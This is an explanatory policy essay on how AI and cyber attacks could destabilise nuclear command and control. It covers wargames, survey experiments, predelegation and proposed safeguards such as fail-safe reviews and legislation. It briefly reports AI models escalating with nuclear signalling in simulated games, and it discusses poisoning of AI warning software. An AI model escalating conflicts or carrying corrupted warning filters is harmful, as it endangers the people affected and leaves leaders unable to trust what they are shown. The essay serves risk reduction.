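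The sceptics are probably right about the typical case, a hack or a fake video outside a crisis. Their argument weakens when waiting seems dangerous. Unlike an attack on a hotel, an attack on a warning satellite or command link may look like the first stage of a strike. Officials who think they are about to lose their ability to retaliate cannot take a week to find the culprit. Acton identifies three main ways that cyber operations could escalate by accident, one of which is that a state in a confrontation blames its opponent for a third party's operation. The danger is greatest where the same equipment serves nuclear and conventional forces.

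Geography can shorten the time further. Johnson points to the 1999 and 2019 crises between India and Pakistan. A missile can travel between the two countries in minutes, and militant groups with their own motives have often attacked India. After a real attack, such a group could release a forged recording of Pakistani generals ordering it. Indian leaders would already suspect Pakistan, perhaps with good reason, and the public would be demanding retaliation. India's first response would almost certainly be conventional, but it would start a fight between nuclear powers over a forgery that investigators might need days to expose.

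Many sources help only if they are independent and people dare to report what they find. Johnson argues that officials in closed political systems may be afraid to contradict their leader, so an error that fits the leader's beliefs can go uncorrected. In any system, a leader who reads social media directly can bypass the analysts, as Pakistan's defence minister did. Governments may also misjudge how their rivals will react to an accusation. Zatsepina (2026), who uses Russia as her main case, argues that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently, and that the speed and opacity of AI make misperceptions between them more likely.

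Iklé's objection applies only to attackers with a country to lose. A terrorist group may have none, but such groups are also the least able to disturb a nuclear warning system. AI could matter most here, if it gives small groups abilities that only cautious governments have had until now. The public evidence for that is strongest for forged media and attacks on ordinary computer networks, and there is almost none for nuclear command.

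## How players in crisis games react to hacked command systems

There is no public record of anyone disabling a nuclear-armed state's command network in a crisis, so the best evidence of how leaders might react comes from games. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. Sessions took place at universities, at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, at the US Naval War College, online, and after a meeting of Indian and Pakistani experts in Bangkok. Most players were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

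### Two crises and four groups

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, an invented country with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour called Other State. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in one of Our State's regions, declares that it now rules the region, and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each crisis, the teams chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan in their own words.

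The teams differed only in what they knew about hacking. Schneider and colleagues randomly gave some teams an exploit that would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others learned that Other State had such an exploit against their own NC3. Some teams had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither. The handouts described the attack as very likely to succeed, fairly covert, and effective for an unknown length of time.

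| What the team had | Raised its nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9% of teams did, and all of them had an exploit. The share of teams that put their nuclear forces on alert rose from 33% to 81%. It reached almost 90% among teams with an exploit and was lowest among those with only a vulnerability.

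### Why the exploit mattered more than the vulnerability

The teams with only a vulnerability were not the most likely to use nuclear weapons, contrary to what many strategists' predictions implied. In 1987 Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, warned that the superpowers might come to fear the weakness of their command systems so much that they would consider striking first.

A vulnerability in their command system made players more careful, because they doubted that their weapons would work. On teams with only a vulnerability, 60% of players said it had led to nuclear restraint in the first crisis, and 48% said so in the second. In their plans, no team gave fear of being hacked as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

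Teams with an exploit saw a chance to disarm the enemy. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote about counterforce, meaning attacks on Other State's nuclear weapons and command system. Twenty of them relied on hacking, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four planned not to use it. One exploit-only team planned to hack the command system, tell Other State what it had done, and give it three hours to withdraw or face a nuclear attack. Other teams raised their nuclear alert in case the enemy hit back.

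Players often described the exploit as less escalatory than other options because it seemed covert, but it encouraged much more aggressive plans. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that a secret cyber weapon makes its owner dangerously confident.

The nuclear results are based on very few cases. Three of the sessions listed in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* stopped after the first crisis, so only about 95 teams played the second, and 9% of them is about nine teams. If half the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half is about 1 in 500, so the exploit probably did matter. But the gap between 21% and 11% amounts to two or three teams and could easily be luck. The difference in alerts during the first crisis is also weak evidence, since a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in five if the groups were of similar size.

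Schneider and colleagues call the players overconfident because they trusted the exploit and played down the vulnerability, even though the handouts described the two in nearly identical language. But players with an exploit read that it had a high probability of success, whereas players with a vulnerability read an intelligence report that Other State thought its attack would probably succeed. It is reasonable to be more doubtful about a second-hand report of an enemy's opinion.

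The teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second crisis, a little over 30% of them included one in their plans anyway, and many of those made it central to their strategy. Nothing in their briefing suggested that such an attack would work.

### What the game could not test

The exploit was probably much stronger than a real one would be. Schneider and colleagues chose an extreme case so that, if hacking still made no difference, they could more confidently rule out its effect. They acknowledge that such an effective attack is unlikely unless the enemy has a very centralised network with few back-ups. The 21% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often real governments with an exploit would use nuclear weapons.

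Other State also never responded. No team saw its exploit fail, learned that the enemy had discovered it, or faced a counter-attack. The vulnerable teams knew that Other State could cut their command links, but they never lost contact with their forces or had to decide what to do in the minutes afterward, when fear might have a stronger effect.

The two countries had equal arsenals, which also limits what we can learn from the game about fear as a motive for striking first. A state that expects to lose nearly all of its 20 missiles has more reason to fire early than Our State did. The results are good evidence that a large nuclear power would not strike first just because it knew of a weakness in its command system, but much weaker evidence about a country with a small arsenal, such as North Korea.

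Teams may also be more cautious than individuals. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons, though an American president's advisers have no power to do this.

### What the results suggest about AI

The game did not involve AI, but one result probably applies to flaws found by AI too, because players were reacting to the belief that they could disable the enemy's weapons. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, or just makes leaders think it has, more governments could face the same temptation as the exploit teams.

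It also wouldn't necessarily help if both sides had the same ability. In the first crisis, vulnerable teams used their exploit about half as often as teams that weren't vulnerable, so the vulnerability seems to have deterred some of them. But by the second crisis, 92% of the vulnerable teams used it. Some said they had to act because their own system might already be compromised.

The game cannot show whether leaders would trust an exploit found by AI as much as one found by their own specialists, or how AI-generated warnings and advice would affect them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) reports that participants in its research, which included a tabletop exercise, discounted information from AI decision-support tools. This seems to be evidence against automation bias when people know that advice comes from a machine. Shanahan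 is concerned about AI output that reaches a president without a label, which the president would not know to discount.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised experiment from early 2023 in which crisis-game players with at least ten years of national security experience received different information about how far a rival had adopted AI. The information had no observable effect on their strategy. However, the experiment did not give players an AI-built exploit or an AI adviser.

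More recent exercises with human players have not filled the gap:

- In April 2025 more than 60 officials, technical experts and others discussed four possible futures for AI in nuclear command, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025). In one, Russia, Pakistan and North Korea adopt AI aggressively while the United States and China hold back. The exercise produced discussion, not measurements of how people behaved.
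- In November 2025 defence attachés from NATO countries played through an Arctic crisis against an AI opponent. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) explains that the purpose was to see whether an off-the-shelf AI system could convincingly imitate a rival state, not to evaluate the attachés' decisions. If it can, similar systems could provide the live opponent that Schneider's game lacked.

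In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) calls for experimental wargames that compare human players who have AI decision support with those who have none. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes 21 games between AI models, and in all of them at least one side used nuclear signalling. Such games are no substitute for wargames with human players, because they are evidence of how the models behave, not of how a president or general would react.

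### Handing over the decision to fire

No team with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, but many vulnerable teams, with or without an exploit, weakened negative control. They worried that a hack could block a launch order, so they gave lower commanders advance authority to fire or planned to automate the launch. Schneider and colleagues quote several such plans but do not count them, so it is hard to tell how common they were.

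One team that had both an exploit and a vulnerability separated part of its nuclear force from NC3. It ordered lower-level commanders to retaliate for "either a nuclear attack or successful attack on our NC3", and planned to tell Other State about the order. Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A third wanted to emphasise its "dead hand" orders, a reference to the Soviet system Perimetr.

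Perimetr combined automation with predelegation. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to fire.

These plans are partly a form of deterrence. An enemy has less reason to cut the command links when missiles will be launched anyway, but only if it knows about the plans and believes them. The wargame had no opponent, so it did not test whether an enemy would believe the teams' announcements.

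### How people respond to automated threats

In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania used three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. All three experiments described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft.

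In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and Western intelligence confirms that the system is on. In theory, automation makes a threat to start a nuclear war more believable because a computer would launch even when doing so is suicidal.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
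|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seemed more likely to carry out the threat | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| People were more willing to back down | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, support for defying Putin fell by 9 points |
| An accidental launch seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

The second survey used milder wording and left out a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. That may explain why one of the effects became too small to distinguish from chance.

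The results for members of Parliament are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought it would be easier to justify retreating from a machine. The experiment did not test either explanation.

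Much of the effect came from making an explicit nuclear threat, whether or not it was automated. *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz's earlier version of the study, reports that the politicians put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3% after a vague warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat and 39.1% after an automated one. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), their article for a wider audience, states that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first survey clearly found both effects.

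The experiments also concern an aggressor trying to keep other countries out of a war, whereas the vulnerable wargame teams wanted to protect their own ability to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz leave to future research the question of whether automation would help deter a major cyber attack. A real government would also have to persuade its enemy that the system existed and was switched on, but the survey respondents learned this from their own side's intelligence agencies. The results suggest that some leaders could be tempted to try automation. Schwartz and Horowitz think states should prepare for that possibility but strongly oppose adopting such systems.

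### More exposure to false alarms and false flags

The team that authorised retaliation for an attack on NC3 had a logical answer to a left-of-launch attack, because an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by cutting the command links if cutting them is the signal to fire. But links also fail for other reasons, as in 2010, when a loose circuit card cut contact with 50 American missiles. If a similar fault had happened in a crisis under that team's orders, commanders who mistook it for a hack would have had authority to start a nuclear war.

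How dangerous such an arrangement is depends largely on what sets it off:

| Signal for retaliation | Attack it is meant to defeat | What could set it off by mistake | What a third party would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion at home and no contact with leaders, as in Perimetr | Killing or isolating the leaders | A nuclear accident during a communications failure | Explode a nuclear weapon and cut the links |
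| Warning of incoming missiles | Destroying missiles before they can be fired | A sensor error, as in 1983 | Deceive the warning system |
| An attack on the command network | Blocking the launch order | An equipment fault, or spying that looks like sabotage | Disrupt the network and leave the rival to take the blame |

Perimetr's launch condition is the hardest to fake or to meet by accident. The fictional Russian system in the surveys is much easier to trigger, because it fires on a warning before anything has exploded. An order to retaliate for a hack is the most vulnerable to a false-flag attack, since hackers without nuclear weapons might be able to set it off.

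Delegation also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose an outage isolates 20 crews, each with authority to fire and a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the enemy has attacked. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is about 18%. But the enemy would have to stop all 20 crews to prevent retaliation.

A commander cut off from the capital would also struggle to spot a false flag. Officials in the capital might compare forensic evidence, question the accused government, or learn that that government had lost satellites too. The commander may know only that the links are dead and that the orders name an enemy. An automatic system would not investigate unless its designers had built it to. Even Kaspersky's specialists took four days to become suspicious of the Olympic forgery.

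Automation would also give attackers another piece of software to target. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could use an automated launch system to start a war between their enemies, or that a state could disable it before a first strike, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

The best argument for accepting some of these risks is that a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate has less reason to fire early. Schneider and colleagues recognise that granting authority in advance may ease the pressure to strike first at the expense of safety and control. The argument makes some sense for a system that waits for nuclear explosions and leaves the final decision to an officer, but little for one that responds to a warning or a broken communications link, because that system would itself fire early.

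## Measures that could keep the gains and reduce the danger

A government that fears its command network could be hacked has alternatives to predelegation and automatic retaliation. It can make the network harder to deceive or disable, give its leaders more time to decide, or agree on limits with its rivals.

| Measure | What it guards against | Main cost | Could rivals check it? | Status in December 2026 |
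|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning channels that share no AI component | One corrupted program making two sensors agree | Duplicate software and a slower picture | No | The US rule covers types of sensor; no public rule covers their software |
| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | A conventional attack that looks like a nuclear one | Very high | Partly | The United States is moving the other way |
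| Non-digital back-ups | Hacking and software failure | Slower work, constant practice, sometimes weaker control | Partly | Some exist |
| Adversarial testing | Software flaws and manipulated inputs | Delay | No | Partial |
| Fail-safe reviews | Hidden weaknesses across the whole system | Low | Only that a review took place | Proposed for every nuclear state |
| Waiting rules | False alarms and false flags | Possible loss of missiles in silos | Mostly not | US policy deliberately unclear |
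| Human-control pledges | Automated launch | Very low | No | US-Chinese statement of 2024 |
| Ban on attacking NC3 | Hacking by states | Giving up intelligence and some left-of-launch options | Only by catching intruders | Proposed |
| Crisis channels | False flags and misread attacks | Low | Yes, by using them | Older hotlines work; a wider system is in development |

Most of the technical measures help a state even if no rival adopts them, so it matters less that rivals can't check them.

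### Using AI in only one warning channel

Agreement between two sensors provides little confirmation if the same flawed software processes both reports. One remedy is to process satellite and radar data with separate programs, written by different teams and trained on different data, and have people compare the results.

A government could keep most of AI's benefit by using it in only one warning channel. With the invented error rates used earlier, an alarm from two independent sensors was real about 50% of the time. If an AI filter removed 90% of the satellite channel's false alarms while older rule-based software handled the radar, that figure would rise to 91%. Filtering both channels would raise it to 99%, but only if the two filters never made the same mistake. An enemy who corrupted the satellite filter would still have to deceive the radar.

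The military would pay for two sets of software, two certifications and more staff. Officers would have to reconcile two pictures in the few minutes available. Independence is also hard to prove, because two teams that train their software on the same recorded launches, or write code with the same frontier model, could introduce the same flaw.

### Separation and back-ups

Schneider gives governments two options for protecting the processing hubs and command posts that an attacker would most like to reach. They can build several overlapping sites, which is the safest and most expensive choice, or harden the few they have. Hardening is cheaper, but it relies on defenders keeping attackers out, and nobody can easily prove that they will. The British hacking tests of 2026 make hardening look riskier, although nobody was defending the simulated network.

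Separating nuclear from conventional networks would reduce the dangers of entanglement. But a state would need satellites, radios and processing centres that it would use little in a conventional war, and its software would no longer benefit from combining all the data. American commanders have tended to favour more integration. In a July 2026 speech, Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, recalled that STRATCOM's commander had in 2024 linked advanced AI to "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

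A state could tell its rivals which satellites served only nuclear missions, so that the rivals could avoid attacking those satellites in a conventional war. But an enemy planning a first strike could use the same list to choose targets. A cheaper compromise would be to use the same sensors for nuclear and conventional missions but keep the final links between command posts and nuclear weapons separate, since those links carry little data and gain the least from AI.

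Schneider also recommends planning for manual operation. Britain's letters of last resort, kept on paper in submarines' safes, are an extreme example of a non-digital back-up. Hackers can't alter them, but the captain must decide alone whether the government still exists. A missile that steers only by its own instruments is immune to false satellite signals, but it is somewhat less precise.

Back-ups also depend on people who can use them, so crews who rely on software every day will need regular practice without it. Even with practice, operators reading raw radar data could not follow hundreds of objects at once. The space-independent network that Air Force Global Strike Command is developing is digital, so it would protect against the loss of satellites better than against a flaw in its own code.

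### Testing before deployment

In adversarial testing, specialists attack a system as an enemy would before it enters service. Frontier models have made part of this work much cheaper, judging by the $168 median cost of the best British test runs. Delay and the need for secrecy are bigger drawbacks than the expense, because a successful test produces a list of weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

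Testing works best against ordinary software flaws. It is less reliable against targeted data poisoning, because the testers would have to guess which input triggers the failure. It also can't show that a very rare failure is rare enough to be acceptable in a nuclear warning system.

American law has started to require more testing. The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to LawAI, a research institute. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would make the Pentagon's test office check that AI and autonomous systems work "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, and without enough specialists the office could complete the required paperwork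 without testing the systems properly.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review covers the whole nuclear system, including its procedures and people. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one at the end of the Cold War, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022.

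In the September 2026 proposal, Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the initiative, calls for a new generation of reviews, in every nuclear-armed country, that take account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central and that engineers could test the technology adequately. Williams thinks AI may have undermined all three assumptions. She adds that the people building frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a useful review would need both groups.

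Reviewers could follow a simulated warning from the sensor to the president and record every program that processed it. This would show whether two supposedly independent reports shared a component, and whether a language model had written part of the president's briefing. Shanahan wants governments to trace these influences before a crisis, and a fail-safe review is a practical way to do it.

A review costs much less than a new satellite network and requires no treaty. Making it independent is harder, because most people with the necessary clearances have worked for the organisations they would be judging. Governments would also keep the findings secret, so rivals could not check them. Governments could still exchange review methods, or at least announce that a review had happened. The initiative bases its case on reasoning and past close calls. No public study measures how many accidents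 such reviews have prevented.

### Rules that give leaders time

Shanahan notes that launch on warning may leave leaders only minutes to make a nuclear decision, but that in other situations they could have days or weeks. A government could decide in advance which situations require speed and forbid hurried action in the rest.

A modest rule for missile warnings would require the president to wait for a second type of sensor to confirm the attack before firing. On Blair's timeline this is barely possible, since ground radars detect the missiles by about the fifteenth minute and the president must decide by about the seventeenth. A stricter rule would forbid firing before the first nuclear explosion. This would protect much better against false alarms, but the United States could lose most of its 400 land-based missiles and would have to rely on its submarines and any surviving bombers. A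 country without submarines at sea might lose all its nuclear weapons.

A waiting rule could forbid nuclear use, and attacks on another state's nuclear command network, for a fixed period after a cyber attack, to allow time to identify the attacker. The period would have to be fairly long. Kaspersky found the first sign of forgery in the Olympic malware four days after the attack, so a three-day rule would have expired too early.

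Such a rule would need an exception for a cyber attack that seemed to be the start of a nuclear strike, and a clever impostor would try to give that impression. Leaders could use the waiting time to switch to back-up links or launch bombers, which a president can recall. These steps protect the ability to retaliate, though a nervous rival might read them as preparations for war.

An American president could issue either rule as guidance and abandon it in seconds. Rivals could have more confidence in a physical delay, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, because inspectors could see it. But in a crisis, both sides might race to put the warheads back, and the side that finished first would have a dangerous advantage.

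### Pledges of human control

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Peru, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement.

President Trump has kept to the principle of human control while pushing for faster adoption of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) describes a memorandum of 5 June that orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced systems faster but keep them controllable and accountable. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

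A pledge of this kind doesn't protect the information that the human decision-makers rely on. If corrupted software made two sensors show the same false attack, a president could order retaliation and human crews could carry it out, starting a war without breaking the pledge.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes the same objection, that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depended on AI-generated assessments or if events moved too fast for them to manage without AI. Kimball adds that speed could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. He quotes STRATCOM's commander, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, a role compatible with every pledge so far.

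Supporters can reply that the pledge addresses a different danger. An automatic system would act on a false alarm before anyone could doubt it, and evidence from wargames and past alarms suggests that people often doubt nuclear warnings. The surveys about automated threats suggest that some leaders might find such a system tempting. A public promise would make building one more embarrassing and would require leaders to give up almost nothing.

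These commitments may not last under pressure. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, observed that they depend on time and circumstance. The American military saw no need for autonomous nuclear weapons, partly because it did not see other nuclear powers building them. Rivals' pledges help preserve that situation, but a credible rumour that one had cheated could end it. Outsiders could not easily disprove the rumour, because satellite images can't show whether a launch computer waits for a human.

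A more ambitious pledge would cover the warning as well as the decision. Governments might promise to keep at least one source of warning that reaches the leader without passing through AI. Rivals could not verify this either, but each government would have its own interest in keeping the promise.

### A ban on attacking nuclear command

Proposals to put nuclear command networks off limits to hackers are more than a decade old. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested in 2014 that the United States, Russia and China agree to stay out of one another's systems, but no such agreement exists.

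Verification is the most obvious difficulty. Satellites can count missile silos, but an exploit is code, and inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. Even a state that honestly destroyed its exploits could use AI to find new flaws.

The parties would also have to agree on what the ban covered. A ban limited to purely nuclear systems would leave out the shared satellites and data centres where a mistake is most likely, while one that protected everything connected to nuclear command could cover much of a modern military. Each state might have to tell its rivals which networks mattered most, and few would want to.

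Governments also have strong reasons to refuse a ban on hacking nuclear command systems. The United States wants to be able to stop North Korean missiles before launch, and hacking North Korea's command system is one way to do that. Spies value access to a rival's network because it can show that the rival is not preparing to fire. The political climate is also poor, since New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. Terrorists and criminal hackers would ignore a ban anyway.

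A ban could reduce the danger even if it didn't stop every attack. Each state already searches its own networks for intruders, so cheating would carry some risk of exposure. The ban would also give cautious officials an argument against reckless operations, and even a modest drop in spying would leave fewer intrusions that a frightened government could mistake for sabotage.

A ban could also help investigators identify a third party. In the earlier attribution example, an official who was 90% sure of a rival's guilt was still 64% sure after seeing 5-to-1 evidence for someone else. If a ban led the rival to cut its intrusions by two-thirds while impostors carried on as before, the official should start out 75% sure and be only 38% sure after seeing the same evidence. The ban wouldn't stop non-state groups from attacking, but governments would be less likely to blame each other for those attacks.

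This benefit depends on each side believing that the other mostly complies, because officials who assumed that everyone was cheating would have no reason to change their estimates. A ban would also make any intrusion traced to a rival more alarming, because the rival would have broken a promise to get in. Governments might more easily reach a private understanding that each would require its leader's approval before its hackers touched a system that might be nuclear.

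### Crisis channels

Governments that suspect a false flag need a quick way to compare what has happened to them. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It has always carried text instead of voice, which is useful now that software can imitate a leader's speech.

The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to prevent conflict or escalation by "building a resilient global communications system", according to the institute's description alongside *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026). A system open to many countries could help in a crisis between states that have no reliable link or whose normal links have failed.

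Two governments can easily verify a channel because both can test it, but neither can make the other answer. In February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even when leaders talk, they learn little from a simple denial. Two governments could agree in advance to exchange specific facts, such as when each lost a satellite, though neither would want to reveal too much about its losses.

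### American legislation

Congress has so far passed cautious language on AI and nuclear weapons. In 2024 the House approved a ban on using federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control. Negotiators then settled on milder wording, according to *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024) by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that had supported the ban. The enacted version, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, states that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or the checking of command messages, and that presidential decisions on nuclear use should still require positive human action, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

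Three texts from 2026 would go further:

| Text | Nuclear uses of AI it would ban | AI that selects nuclear targets | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill, S. 4113 (17 March) | "Execution of launching or detonating" a weapon | Not banned | Referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656 (2 June) | The same, plus target selection | Banned | Referred to the same committee |
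| Senate committee's defence bill (June) | Any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | Not banned | Merged with the House bill in a compromise released on 8 December |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let the defence secretary waive its limits on some autonomous weapons, but not its nuclear ban. It contains no requirements for warning software.

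Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closer to addressing the problem of a deceived leader. For uses it classes as "high-consequence", a senior Pentagon official would have to confirm in writing that the system had passed realistic tests and had fallback procedures. The people responsible would have to be able to override the system and, where technically feasible, see the basis for its important outputs. AI companies working for the Pentagon would have to report poisoned data or a compromised supply chain within 72 hours. Senior officials would also have to approve AI-supported hacking likely to affect outside networks, a requirement that could cover some left-of-launch attacks. The bill's bans would not apply to defensive cybersecurity.

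The bill is less clear about early warning. Its definition of high-consequence AI mentions any use related to NC3, but the list of uses the Pentagon must classify that way includes only nuclear targeting and launch. Software that filters missile warnings might therefore fall outside the testing rules unless the defence secretary chose to include it. The New Republic dismissed the bill as requiring a human in the loop when there already is one. That fairly describes the launch ban, but it overlooks the ban on target selection and the testing and reporting rules. The bill had no co-sponsors when Gillibrand introduced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

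Read strictly, the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills' ban on AI in the "execution" of a launch might cover software that reroutes a president's genuine launch order around a damaged communications link. The committee's wording, which bans AI in the "decision" to launch, would more clearly allow such software. The committee also wants a central record of AI failures and near misses that future fail-safe reviews could use.

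On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise based on their committee's bill and the version that the House passed on 22 July. The compromise still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on protecting weapon systems against cyber attack and a trial of automated tools for securing the data that AI systems use. Negotiators had softened the House's nuclear AI ban two years earlier, so the final law may differ from the Senate committee's June wording.
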